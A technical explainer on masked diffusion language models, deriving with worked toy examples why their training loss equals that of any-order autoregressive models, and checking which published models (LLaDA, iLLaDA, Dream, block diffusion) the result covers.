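# Masked diffusion language models as any-order autoregressive models

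## Left-to-right, masked and diffusion language models

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most large language models generate text one token at a time, from left to right. A masked diffusion language model instead starts with a mask symbol in every position and replaces the masks with tokens, not necessarily from left to right. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) describes masking as the dominant choice for large-scale diffusion on discrete data, especially language.

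Both designs break the probability of a whole text into predictions of single tokens. The chain rule of probability allows this for any order of the tokens.

### The chain rule, in any order

Take a text of L tokens, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_L)$. The conditional probability of b given a is, by definition, p(a, b) / p(a). Applying that definition again and again gives the chain rule:

$$p(x) = p(x_1)\, p(x_2 \mid x_1)\, p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \cdots p(x_L \mid x_1, \dots, x_{L-1})$$

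This factorisation is exact. *A Deep and Tractable Density Estimator* (Uria, Murray and Larochelle, 2013) points out that it assumes no independence between the variables, so a model of this form can be limited only by how well it represents each factor.

Reading order plays no special part here. Take three tokens in the order third, first, second:

$$p(x_3) \cdot \frac{p(x_1, x_3)}{p(x_3)} \cdot \frac{p(x_1, x_2, x_3)}{p(x_1, x_3)} = p(x_1, x_2, x_3)$$

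Each denominator cancels the numerator before it, and the same cancellation works for any permutation σ of the positions:

$$p(x) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} p\big(x_{\sigma(k)} \mid x_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, x_{\sigma(k-1)}\big)$$

A text of L tokens has L! chain-rule factorisations, one for each ordering of its tokens (six for three tokens, over three million for ten). Under a fixed joint distribution, all of them give the text the same probability.

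A toy language makes this concrete. Suppose it has only four texts, each two words long, with these probabilities:

| | tea | juice | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **hot** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **cold** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **total** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Dividing a cell by its row total gives the probability of the second word given the first, and dividing it by its column total gives the probability of the first given the second.

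| Order | First prediction | Second prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Reading order | P(hot) = 0.5, P(cold) = 0.5 | P(tea given hot) = 0.8, P(juice given hot) = 0.2, P(tea given cold) = 0.2, P(juice given cold) = 0.8 |
| Reverse order | P(tea) = 0.5, P(juice) = 0.5 | P(hot given tea) = 0.8, P(cold given tea) = 0.2, P(hot given juice) = 0.2, P(cold given juice) = 0.8 |

For "hot tea", reading order gives P(hot) × P(tea given hot) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The reverse order gives P(tea) × P(hot given tea) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

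The two orders also give the same factors here, but only because the table is symmetric. If "cold tea" had probability 0.3 and "cold juice" 0.2, reading order would still give 0.5 × 0.8, while the reverse order would give 0.7 × 0.571 (rounded). Both products are 0.4. The chain rule guarantees that every order gives the same probability for the whole text, but not the same factors at each step.

Which factors a model has matters for computation. A model with only the reading-order factors can still work out P(hot given tea) by Bayes' rule, as (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The denominator is a sum over every possible first word, which is easy to compute with two candidates but infeasible with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and a gap of twenty positions. *Neural Autoregressive Distribution Estimation* (2016) draws the general conclusion that, under a fixed order,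 the only conditionals one can compute efficiently are those whose known variables come at the start of that order. Two models can therefore represent the same distribution but differ greatly in which conditionals they return directly.

### Left-to-right models

A left-to-right model uses one network to compute every factor of the reading-order product, which are the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. Training on a very large body of text raises the log probability that the network gives to each actual next token. The term "autoregressive" is broader and covers any model that predicts elements one at a time in some order, each from the ones before it.

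The network is nearly always a transformer, whose layers pass information between input elements through an operation called attention. Causal attention lets each element draw only on itself and the elements before it in the input, while bidirectional attention lets each element draw on all the others as well.

Causal attention suits reading-order prediction because no position has access to the token it must predict, so one run of the network over a finished text yields all L factors at once. *Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (Hoogeboom, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2021) notes that sampling still takes one step per element, because each prediction needs the previous result as input.

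### BERT and the masked language model

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) was designed to learn good internal representations of text for tasks such as question answering, where the words after a given word matter as much as the words before it. This called for bidirectional attention, which breaks ordinary next-token training. Over several layers, information about a word flows to its neighbours and back, so the network could "predict" the word by copying it.

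Devlin and colleagues trained BERT by picking 15% of the tokens at random and having the network recover them from the rest. Of the chosen tokens, 80% become a mask symbol, 10% become a random other token and 10% stay as they are. The last two cases are meant to reduce the mismatch between training and later use on real text, where the mask symbol never appears. A network trained this way is called a masked language model.

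In the toy language, hiding "tea" in "hot tea" trains the network towards P(tea given hot) = 0.8, and hiding "hot" trains it towards P(hot given tea) = 0.8. These are clean-data conditionals, the probabilities of a hidden token given the visible ones under the distribution of uncorrupted text. Even with unlimited training, BERT only approximates them, because about 1.5% of its input tokens are random replacements and its predictions must account for visible tokens that may be wrong.

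The larger gap concerns generation, which has to start with both words missing. If training always leaves one of the two words visible, the network is never trained on that case. BERT, with a 15% masking rate, has much the same problem, because it is mostly trained to fill small holes in nearly complete text and almost never to start a text.

The obvious remedy is to vary the amount of masking. *Probabilistically Masked Language Model Capable of Autoregressive Generation in Arbitrary Word Order* (2020) trained a bidirectional transformer this way and reported text comparable in quality to that of GPT, the left-to-right model of the time.

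### Training on every order at once

The idea of learning all the orders is older than BERT, and it came from outside language modelling. Uria, Murray and Larochelle were estimating distributions over general data vectors and wanted to fill in any missing part from any known part. One network per order would need D! networks for D variables. They used a single network for all of them and minimised the average loss over orders. For text, the loss reads:

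$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{any-order}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\, \sum_{k=1}^{L} -\log p_\theta\big(x_{\sigma(k)} \mid x_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, x_{\sigma(k-1)}\big) \right]$$

Here σ is a uniformly random order, and $p_\theta$ is the network with parameters θ. A model trained with this loss is an any-order autoregressive model. On "hot tea", a perfect model has a loss of −log 0.4, about 0.92 nats, with either order of prediction.

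If a network's predictions depend only on which tokens are visible and where, it must supply a conditional for every position given every subset of the other positions, or L × 2^(L−1) conditionals for each text of L tokens. A two-token text requires four, compared with two for a left-to-right model, and a twenty-token text requires more than ten million, compared with twenty. A real network approximates these with one set of parameters, and nothing forces its approximations to be consistent with each other. Uria and colleagues note that different orders will not, in general, give the same probability for a given data point. The orders agree exactly in the toy language because of its table, but a trained network has to learn that agreement.

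The first version of their method performed badly because it set missing inputs to zero, so the network couldn't distinguish them from inputs whose value was actually zero. Adding a marker for which inputs were present was crucial. For language, Hoogeboom and colleagues marked missing inputs with an extra vocabulary entry, the mask symbol used in today's models.

Training can also use less computation, because any token not yet revealed could come next in a random order. The procedure can therefore reveal a random subset, have the network predict all the remaining tokens in one run, and average over those predictions. Hoogeboom and colleagues observed that the training term for each subset size resembles BERT's objective with a fixed number of masked tokens, so the procedure in effect trains a collection of BERTs, one for each possible number of masks.

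### The masking process

In image generation, a diffusion model's forward process adds a little random noise at a time until nothing of the image remains, and a network learns to reverse this process. Text is made of discrete symbols, so it has no obvious equivalent of a slightly noisy image. *Structured Denoising Diffusion Models in Discrete State-Spaces* (Austin, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general framework for discrete data in which noise changes one symbol into another according to a table of transition probabilities.

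One choice of table gives uniform-state diffusion, which replaces tokens with other tokens at random. Another, which Austin and colleagues credit partly to the success of BERT, turns tokens into a mask symbol and never turns them back. They call the mask an absorbing state, so the method is known as absorbing-state diffusion, though it is now usually called masked diffusion. In the toy language, a text that reads "cold tea" after uniform noise may be the original or a corrupted "hot tea". Masking avoids this ambiguity because every visible word is from the original text and every missing word is marked by a mask.

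The forward process runs from time t = 0 (clean text) to t = 1 (all masks). In the simplest and most common version, each token has been masked independently with probability t by time t. At t = 0.3, "hot tea" is intact with probability 0.49, has only "hot" masked with probability 0.21, has only "tea" masked with probability 0.21, and is entirely masked with probability 0.09. Once a token is masked, it stays masked for the rest of the process (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024, *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*).

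We can picture this process as drawing an independent random time for each token, uniform between 0 and 1, and hiding the token from that time on. Each token is then hidden at time t with probability t, as required. The times also put the tokens in a random order, and every order is equally likely because the times are independent and uniform.

Generation reverses the masking process, going from all masks at t = 1 to none at t = 0. In a step from time t back to an earlier time s, a token still masked at t has a masking time between 0 and t, and the probability that this time falls before s is s/t. The token therefore stays masked with probability s/t, and with probability 1 − s/t the sampler fills it with a draw from the network's prediction. *LLaDA-V* (2025) describes the step this way and adds that tokens already filled in remain unchanged.

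In the toy language, both positions start as masks. If the second position fills first, a perfect network gives "tea" probability 0.5 and then, with "tea" in place, gives "hot" probability 0.8, so the probability of "hot tea" is 0.4. If the first position fills first, multiplying P(hot) by P(tea given hot) gives the same result. This assumes that the two words are filled in separate steps. They share a step one time in ten with ten equal steps, and one time in a thousand with a thousand. *Self-Speculative Masked Diffusions* (2025) describes the exact reverse process as revealing one token at a time, and notes that many practical samplers reveal several at once to save time.

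Training samples one masking rate for each text instead of simulating the whole process. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which trains an 8-billion-parameter model this way, draws a rate t at random between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability t, and scores the network's predictions at the masked positions with a weight of 1/t. The paper identifies the random rate as the important difference from BERT. Varying the rate trains the network on every stage of generation, from fully masked to nearly complete text, and makes the loss a bound on the log probability of the text. Sahoo and colleagues derive the same kind of objective and describe it as a weighted average of masked language modelling losses.

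### Same conditionals, different models

The any-order model and the masked diffusion model are very similar. Both reveal tokens in a random order and use a network trained to predict hidden tokens from visible ones. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (Ou, Nie and colleagues, 2024) proved that the two models' training losses are equal, and *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) uses the two names interchangeably.

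Models with equal losses can still have different architectures. According to *Esoteric Language Models* (2025), left-to-right models usually have causal attention and masked diffusion models usually have bidirectional attention. Any-order and masked diffusion models can also differ in this way. *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) associates any-order models with causal attention and masked diffusion models with full attention. Of the two, only causal attention gives the network access to the order of the tokens so far.

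Suppose two networks have both learned the toy language perfectly. The first predicts "tea" from "hot", and the second can also predict "hot" from "tea". Both give "hot tea" a probability of 0.4. Someone who has studied the first kind for years will have methods for scoring its text, sampling from it and monitoring its output for problems, as well as theories about how it works internally. How much of this applies to the second kind depends on what else two models share when they learn the same conditionals, which we can't determine from the table of probabilities.

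## Deriving the equality between the diffusion loss and the any-order loss

The two training losses are equal for any text and any network, trained or not, as long as the masking process meets a few conditions. Ou and colleagues prove this by first working out what a masked diffusion network has to learn (their Theorem 1), then using that result to rewrite the diffusion loss as an average over orders (Theorem 2).

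### What the network has to learn

To undo the masking, a sampler needs the rate at which each masked position should turn into each possible word. For processes of this kind, that reverse rate is the forward masking rate multiplied by a ratio called the concrete score. The numerator is the probability at time t of the partly masked text with the word filled in, and the denominator is its probability at the same time with the mask still there.

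Let λ be the probability that the process has masked a given token by time t (in the simplest version, λ is just t). Take a partly masked text $x_t$ with k masks and L − k visible tokens. Because the process masks tokens independently, every complete text that agrees with the visible tokens turns into $x_t$ with the same probability, $\lambda^k (1-\lambda)^{L-k}$. Adding up all those complete texts gives

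$$p_t(x_t) = \lambda^k (1-\lambda)^{L-k}\; p_0(\text{visible tokens}),$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of clean text. Filling position i with the word w leaves k − 1 masks and adds w to the visible tokens. Dividing the new probability by the old one gives Theorem 1:

$$\frac{p_t(x_t \text{ with } w \text{ at } i)}{p_t(x_t)} = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\; p_0(w \mid \text{visible tokens})$$

Only the first factor depends on time, and its value is known. The second factor is a conditional distribution of the clean data, which is what an any-order model learns.

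In the toy language at λ = 0.3, the text is "hot tea" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.196, and it is a mask followed by "tea" with probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 1.867, or (0.7/0.3) × 0.8. At λ = 0.6, the ratio falls to 0.533, or (0.4/0.6) × 0.8. The 0.8 is P(hot given tea), so only the first factor changes with time.

Theorem 1 also explains why an earlier trick worked. SEDD, a discrete diffusion method by Lou, Meng and Ermon, trained a network to estimate the whole ratio, and it did better when the network's output was multiplied by a fixed time-dependent factor. That factor is (1 − λ)/λ. Among the small models that Ou and colleagues compare, it lowers SEDD's perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard test corpus, from 130.49 to 114.24. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Their own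 model, RADD, has no time input and reaches 111.74 with the same loss. But they also changed the dropout and weight decay, and they say such settings contribute significantly to performance, so this improvement may not come from removing the time input.

### From the diffusion loss to a cross-entropy

SEDD's training loss, the denoising score entropy, compares the network's estimate of the ratio with a target. Consider one masked position whose true token is $x_i$. Write a for (1 − λ)/λ and q(w) for the network's probability of the word w given the visible tokens, so that the estimated ratio for w is a·q(w). If the training text were the only text in the world, the true ratio would be a for $x_i$ and zero for every other word, and these are the targets. With r(t) as the rate at which visible tokens turn into masks, the position contributes to the loss at time t

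$$r(t)\Big[\sum_w a\,q(w) \;-\; a\log\big(a\,q(x_i)\big) \;+\; a\log a - a\Big].$$

The last two terms are a constant that makes the minimum zero. The network's probabilities sum to one, so the first sum is a, which cancels the −a at the end. The term with the logarithm of a product splits into −a log a − a log q($x_i$), and the first part cancels the +a log a. This leaves −a log q($x_i$), which is a times the ordinary cross-entropy of a masked prediction.

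The remaining step is to replace time with the masking probability. Visible tokens make up a fraction 1 − λ of the total and turn into masks at rate r, so dλ = r(1 − λ) dt. The weight r·a·dt is therefore dλ/λ, and the whole loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{\lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{masks at rate } \lambda}\Big[\sum_{i \text{ masked}} -\log q(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\Big]\, d\lambda.$$

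Nie and colleagues used this objective. It depends on the noise schedule, meaning the speed at which λ rises over time, only through the end points of the integral.

Ou and colleagues give a slightly longer derivation that uses an intermediate loss with the factor a inside the logarithm. The leftover terms in that loss vanish only after integration over the full range of λ. If we collect all the terms first, the leftover terms cancel at each value of λ.

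### From masking rates to orders

The integral has a closed form once we sort the mask patterns by the number of masks k. A particular pattern with k masks has probability $\lambda^k(1-\lambda)^{L-k}$. With the weight 1/λ, its total contribution over all rates is

$$\int_0^1 \lambda^{k-1}(1-\lambda)^{L-k}\, d\lambda = \frac{(k-1)!\,(L-k)!}{L!} = \frac{1}{k\binom{L}{k}}.$$

There are $\binom{L}{k}$ patterns with k masks, so dividing by $\binom{L}{k}$ averages over the patterns, and dividing by k averages over the masked positions within a pattern. The diffusion loss is therefore a sum of L averages, one for each k from 1 to L. Each average is the expected loss on one randomly chosen masked token when a random set of k tokens is masked.

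The any-order loss splits into steps in the same way. When k tokens remain to be predicted in a random order, the tokens already revealed are a random set of L − k, and the next token is equally likely to be any of the remaining k, so the expected loss at that step is the average just described. Summing over the L steps shows that the any-order loss equals the diffusion loss, which is Theorem 2.

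A more intuitive argument uses the random masking times from the previous section. At rate λ, a given token is masked with probability λ and contributes to the loss only when masked. The weight 1/λ cancels this probability, so every token counts exactly once in every order. This leaves the token's loss averaged over a uniformly random masking time, given the tokens with later masking times. Generation runs backwards, so it has already filled in those tokens.

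### "Hot tea" by both routes

With exact conditionals, the any-order loss of "hot tea" is −log 0.4, or 0.916 nats. In either order, the first word contributes −log 0.5 = 0.693 and the second −log 0.8 = 0.223.

The diffusion loss at masking rate t has only two cases with anything to predict:

| Masks | Probability at rate t | Loss in nats | After weighting by 1/t and integrating |
|---|---|---|---|
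| Both words | t² | 0.693 + 0.693 = 1.386 | 0.693 |
| Exactly one word | 2t(1 − t) | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| **Total** | | | **0.916** |

In the first row, the integral of t from 0 to 1 is one half, which halves the 1.386. In the second row, the integral of 2(1 − t) is 1.

Now suppose the network puts P(hot given tea) at 0.6 instead of 0.8 and gets everything else right. The loss is still 0.916 nats in reading order, but in reverse order it is 0.693 + 0.511 = 1.204, so the any-order loss is their average, 1.060. In the diffusion loss, the two-mask case still contributes 0.693, and the one-mask case contributes the average of 0.223 and 0.511, which is 0.367. The total is again 1.060, so the equality doesn't depend on the network's predictions being right.

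The loss is an upper bound on the text's negative log probability, as the same faulty network shows. A sampler that picks an order at random and fills in one word at a time will write "hot tea" with probability 0.4 in one order and 0.3 in the other, or 0.35 overall. The text's exact negative log probability under this sampler is −log 0.35 = 1.050 nats, slightly below the loss of 1.060. Hoogeboom and colleagues derive the general bound from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of several numbers' logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of their average. The negative of the loss is therefore an evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable number that never exceeds the log probability the model gives the text. The gap is zero only when all orders give the text the same probability, which is rarely exactly true of trained networks.

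### What the proof assumes about the masking

The first assumption is that at any moment every token has the same chance of being masked, independently of the other tokens and of which token it is. This makes all patterns with the same number of masks equally likely. If the process instead tended to mask later tokens first, generation would tend to fill in earlier tokens first, and the loss would become a weighted average over orders, with more weight on those closer to left-to-right.

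A masking rate that depends on the token itself is a bigger problem for the derivation. If "tea" were masked sooner than "juice", a mask in the second position would be evidence for "tea", and the right prediction would no longer be the clean-data conditional. MD4, a masked diffusion method that Shi and colleagues published in 2024, has a generalised version with schedules of this kind, and Theorem 1 doesn't cover it.

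The process must also end with everything masked. Ou and colleagues state this as a condition on the total noise, which has to grow without limit so that λ reaches 1. If the process for "hot tea" stopped at λ = 0.9, the integral would be 0.782 nats. This is less than the true negative log-likelihood of 0.916, so it can't be an upper bound. The missing 0.134 is the expected negative log-likelihood of the words still visible at the end. A sampler would need another source for those words, which the loss doesn't account for.

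The last assumption is continuous time. In a process with T separate steps, two tokens can be masked in the same step, and the reverse process must then fill in both at once, predicting each without conditioning on the other. For "hot tea" with exact conditionals and T equal steps, the loss is 0.916 + 0.470/T nats, which gives 1.386 for one step, 0.963 for ten and 0.917 for a thousand. The discrete-time loss is still a valid bound for its own sampler, but it equals the any-order loss only in the limit as T goes to infinity.

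Hoogeboom and colleagues measured this effect on text8, a character-level dataset, with sequences of 250 characters. Austin and colleagues' masked diffusion model scored 1.56 bits per character with 20 steps, 1.47 with 256 and 1.45 with 1,000. The any-order model scored 1.43 with 250 steps, one for each character. Some gap should remain even at 1,000 equal steps, because a little over a fifth of the characters still share a step with another. But the any-order model also had a different learning-rate schedule and more training, so the 0.02-bit gap is hard to interpret. The diffusion model's improvement with more steps is better evidence of the effect.

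Using the sum over the number of masks avoids the limit, because the sum contains no time variable. It is exact for a text of any length.

### Networks that take the time as an input

Ou and colleagues' proof is for a network that sees only the partly masked text. Many diffusion networks also receive t. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models Are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, cover this case as well. Their Proposition 3.1 gives the loss as

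$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}}(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{L} \frac{1}{n}\; \mathbb{E}_{n \text{ random masks}}\Big[\sum_{i \text{ masked}} -\log \bar q(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\Big].$$

For a network without a time input, $\bar q$ is the network's prediction, and the formula is the sum over mask counts we have already derived. For a network with a time input, $\log \bar q$ is a weighted average of the network's log predictions for the same masked text at different times. The times at which n masks are likely get the most weight, and under this weighting the fraction of tokens still visible follows a Beta distribution with parameters L − n + 1 and n.

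That distribution is narrow for long texts. With L = 1,024, its standard deviation is at most about 0.016, so the time is nearly equal to the proportion of masks, which the network can compute from its input. Zheng and colleagues found similar performance when they gave the network this proportion instead of the time. According to Ou and colleagues, Sahoo and colleagues had also found that removing the time changed perplexity very little.

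A time input can't lower the best achievable loss either. Averaging log predictions over time gives the log of the geometric mean of the probabilities. These geometric means sum to at most one over the possible tokens, so rescaling them to sum to exactly one never lowers the probability of the true token. For every network that uses the time, there is therefore a possible network without it whose loss is at least as low, though training may not find it.

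Proposition 3.1 also recovers the any-order training procedure from the previous section, which draws n uniformly from 1 to L and multiplies the average loss over the n masked tokens by L. For "hot tea" this gives 2 × 0.693 = 1.386 or 2 × 0.223 = 0.446 with equal probability, so the mean is 0.916. Drawing a masking rate instead gives the same mean but a much wider spread. At a rate of 0.1, for example, the estimate is 13.86 if both words are masked and zero if neither is. Zheng and colleagues report that the training variants perform similarly overall, and that spreading the draws of either the time or the number of masks evenly greatly reduces the variance.

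Ou and colleagues trained the same architecture with each of four losses: the score entropy, their intermediate loss, the integral over λ and the any-order loss. The resulting perplexities were close but not identical, ranging from 35.90 to 37.98 for the small models on WikiText-103 and from 75.16 to 82.08 for the medium models on the Penn Treebank. They attribute the differences to variation in how each loss estimates the gradient from finite data, which leads training to different local optima.

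The derivation suggests that chance explains much of this. RADD's probabilities sum to one, and its noise schedule makes λ almost exactly proportional to t. For any given set of masks, the first three losses then differ only in terms that don't involve the network's parameters, so their gradients are practically the same. Yet these three losses produced both the lowest and the highest Penn Treebank scores among the medium models. The any-order loss, the only one with a really different sampling scheme, scored 79.06, in the middle of the range. These experiments are consistent with the theorem, but they can't show that any one of the four losses trains better models.

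### Same optimum, different loss: the case of BERT

The diffusion loss and the losses used in most earlier masked language modelling have the same minimum but are not equal. Zheng and colleagues state in Proposition 3.2 that, for a network of unlimited capacity, the diffusion loss is smallest when every prediction is the clean-data conditional at every time. The loss is a weighted sum of separate cross-entropies, one for each partly masked text and masked position, and a cross-entropy is smallest when the prediction matches the true distribution. That distribution doesn't depend on the time, because every complete text consistent with a given masked text has the same probability of producing it, and this common factor cancels in Bayes' rule.

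Since each term has its own minimum, the weights don't affect where the minimum is, as long as every number of masks has a positive weight. Zheng and colleagues apply this to two earlier methods, Mask-Predict for text and MaskGIT for images. Both vary the number of masks in training but lack the weight 1/n. Mask-Predict picks the number uniformly and adds up the losses at the masked positions. For "hot tea", the average of 1.386 and 0.223 is 0.805 nats. This is lower than the true negative log-probability of 0.916, so it doesn't bound the probability of the text, but minimising it still leads to the same conditionals.

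A real network, however, has limited capacity and makes errors, and the weights determine which errors increase the loss most. Mask-Predict's loss puts more weight on heavily masked texts than the diffusion loss does, so a finite network trained on it may be better at those texts and worse at nearly complete ones. Equal losses have the same minimum for any network, but this is not guaranteed for losses that share only an ideal optimum.

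BERT's case is weaker still, because the optimal predictions are guaranteed to match only if every number of masks has a positive weight. If training always masks exactly 15% of the tokens, the loss determines the best predictions only for texts with that many masks. Those predictions match the diffusion model's, apart from the effect of BERT's random replacement tokens. If training instead masks each token independently with probability 0.15, every number of masks is possible, and in theory the best predictions match at every masking level. But the probability of masking all of a 100-token text is about 1 in 10⁸², so in practice training would never include the fully masked text from which generation starts.

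With either version, a fixed masking rate gives no bound on the probability of a text. In the toy language, BERT-style training with one word masked has a loss of 0.223 nats for "hot tea", which is the loss for predicting one word given the other. This leaves out the 0.693 nats for predicting the first word, because one word is always visible and visible words add nothing to the loss. *Discrete Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Symbolic Music Generation* (2023) repeats Austin and colleagues' observation that BERT can be seen as a one-step absorbing diffusion model. The comparison fits in that BERT fills all its masks at once. But a one-step process that ended in full masking would have to predict both words with neither visible, for a loss of 1.386 nats, while BERT starts with most of the text visible.

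### How the proof came together

The any-order loss came first. Uria and colleagues had already divided their loss by the number of variables still hidden, which gives the 1/n factor in Proposition 3.1, though they were not working with a diffusion process.

Austin and colleagues started from diffusion in 2021 with D3PM, a general framework of transition tables. As *Discrete Diffusion Models* explains, its key technical point is that the distribution of the previous state has a closed form given the current state and the clean text. A network can therefore predict the clean text, and the formula then gives the distribution of the previous state. *Generative Flows on Discrete State-Spaces* (2024) notes that for masking, the D3PM bound reduces to a weighted cross-entropy, and that its steps correspond to dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of length 1/T. Austin and colleagues compared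 this loss with the any-order loss in an appendix and, in a passage that Ou and colleagues quote, called the two very similar but "not exactly identical", which is correct for a finite number of steps.

Hoogeboom and colleagues closed the gap later that year by letting the number of steps go to infinity. *Discriminator Guidance for Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the noise process in their model as masking exactly one variable at a time. The equality therefore dates from 2021, and Ou and colleagues credit it to Hoogeboom and colleagues.

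Work in 2024 simplified and extended the result. Sahoo and colleagues considered only processes that mix clean data with a fixed noise distribution, an approach that *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) calls simpler and more effective than the general D3PM approach. They and Shi and colleagues independently derived the integral of weighted cross-entropies and showed that the noise schedule doesn't affect it. Shi and colleagues also had a formula close to Theorem 1, but its conditional expectation still included the time variable. Ou and colleagues reduced that term to a clean-data conditional and connected the four losses in one chain of equalities. Zheng and colleagues then covered networks with a time input and added the result about optimal solutions and a matching result for sampling.

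Ou and colleagues present the equality as a way to understand diffusion better, with practical benefits such as a simpler network. Zheng and colleagues, however, think it undermines the case for the diffusion framework. In their view, plain masked models are sufficient, and "masked language models" may be a better name for the text models built this way. The equality shows that the training loss gives no reason to prefer either description, but it doesn't establish which is more fundamental.

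## Checking whether a given model falls under the result

Technical reports on diffusion language models seldom discuss the equality with any-order training, but most include the details needed to tell whether it applies. The training details show whether the model's loss equals the any-order loss, and the generation details show whether the sampler fills in tokens the way that loss assumes.

### Five questions for a technical report

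| Question | Answer that fits the proof | Effect of another answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the noise do to a token? | It replaces the token with a mask symbol. | With random tokens or Gaussian noise, the proof fails. |
| How does training choose the masks and weight the loss? | It draws a rate t uniformly from 0 to 1, masks each token independently with probability t, and weights the loss by 1/t. | Other positive weights keep the ideal predictions but lose the equality. |
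| Does the model work in blocks? | Training masks the whole text at once. | If training works in blocks, the equality holds inside each block. |
| Can a filled-in token change later? | No. | The sampler no longer follows a chain-rule order, and the training target may change too. |
| Does anything besides tokens pass between steps? | No. | The same partly filled text can lead to different predictions. |

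*Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) notes that most recent diffusion language models use masks as their noise. The main alternatives are replacing tokens with random ones and adding Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent tokens. Dieleman's *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) reports that Gaussian methods nearly vanished from language research after 2023 and are now returning. Gaussian noise alters every position, so the network never receives a set of tokens that are certain to be correct.

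The question about masks needs a separate answer for each stage of training. Instruction fine-tuning typically keeps the prompt visible and masks only the response. The equality then holds for the response given the prompt, and this stage does not train the network to predict a prompt from a response. Some developers then add reinforcement learning, which optimises a reward instead of fitting a body of text, so the network's predictions can drift from the clean-data conditionals, as they can in left-to-right models.

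It is harder to find out whether filled-in tokens can change, because "remasking" has two meanings. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, a survey by Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), uses it to mean masking tokens that the sampler had already filled in. In other papers, it means that the sampler predicts every masked position, keeps its most confident predictions and leaves the other positions masked, so filled-in tokens never change.

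Remasking itself changes only the sampler, so the training loss still equals the any-order loss. But some developers also fine-tune the network to overwrite visible tokens, as Kuleshov and colleagues report. This requires training on inputs where some visible tokens are wrong. The best predictions must then allow for errors in the visible tokens, as BERT's do, so they are no longer the exact conditionals of the clean data.

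The last question is mostly about self-conditioning, which feeds information from the network's previous step into the next one. This does little harm to the theory in a masked model, because every token that was visible at the previous step is still visible, so the extra signal gives an ideal network no new information about the masked tokens. A real network may still give different predictions for the same text depending on the order in which the sampler filled it in. This might not show up in the loss, because training usually produces the signal with one extra run of the network instead of a full generation.

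### LLaDA and iLLaDA

The result applies directly to LLaDA, the 8-billion-parameter model of Nie, Zhu and colleagues, because its training uses exactly the masking process and 1/t weight in the proof.

Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, kept this objective for iLLaDA, a successor to LLaDA. The network takes only the partly masked text as input. They trained the model from scratch on 12 trillion tokens, compared with 2.3 trillion for LLaDA. They split 30% of the 8,192-token training sequences into two shorter segments, but this doesn't affect the result, which holds for any length.

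iLLaDA's fine-tuning is closer to the theorem than LLaDA's. Nie, Zhu and colleagues kept prompts visible, but for iLLaDA Nie, Min and colleagues mask the entire sequence, including the prompt and the end-of-text token. The equality therefore covers the prompt and response together. They haven't applied reinforcement learning to the model.

To generate text, iLLaDA's sampler adds a block of masks after the prompt, fills it by repeatedly keeping the most confident predictions, and adds another block if the text hasn't ended. The paper describes this as following LLaDA's "low-confidence remasking", which is harmless here because kept tokens are never masked again. But the order now depends on confidence instead of being random, so the loss corresponds to a different sampler from the one that generates the text. This doesn't change the network's training or what it has learned about each conditional.

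### Dream and DiffuLLaMA

Dream 7B started as Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model. According to Nie, Min and colleagues, Qwen2.5 was trained in the ordinary way on 18 trillion tokens, and Dream's developers then trained it as a diffusion model on another 0.6 trillion. DiffuLLaMA was similarly converted from a Llama model.

A model that began as a left-to-right model can still fall under the result, because the equality holds for any network. Its origin may greatly affect its internal mechanisms, but the equality concerns only the loss.

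The conversion still has to use the right masks and weights, which needs checking for both Dream and DiffuLLaMA. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) lists Dream as trained with full-sequence masking, which meets the condition on blocks. If the weight is 1/t, Dream's loss equals the any-order loss. If the developers weighted some tokens or masking rates more heavily, only the ideal predictions are guaranteed to match, as with Mask-Predict.

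### Block diffusion

Plain masked diffusion needs a fixed text length and must reprocess the whole text at each step. Block diffusion avoids both problems. As Kuleshov and colleagues explain, the model generates blocks from left to right and uses diffusion to fill each one. It can reuse stored computations for finished blocks.

Suppose a text has L tokens in blocks of size B, and write $x^{(b)}$ for block b and $x^{(<b)}$ for everything before it. The chain rule splits the text into blocks, and the theorem applies to each block separately:

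$$-\log p(x) = \sum_{b=1}^{L/B} -\log p\big(x^{(b)} \mid x^{(<b)}\big) \;\le\; \sum_{b=1}^{L/B} \mathcal{L}_{\text{any-order}}\big(x^{(b)} \mid x^{(<b)}\big)$$

With B = 1, this is an ordinary left-to-right model and the two sides are equal. With B = L, it is trained on all orders. For B between 1 and L, the loss averages over only the orders that finish one block before starting the next.

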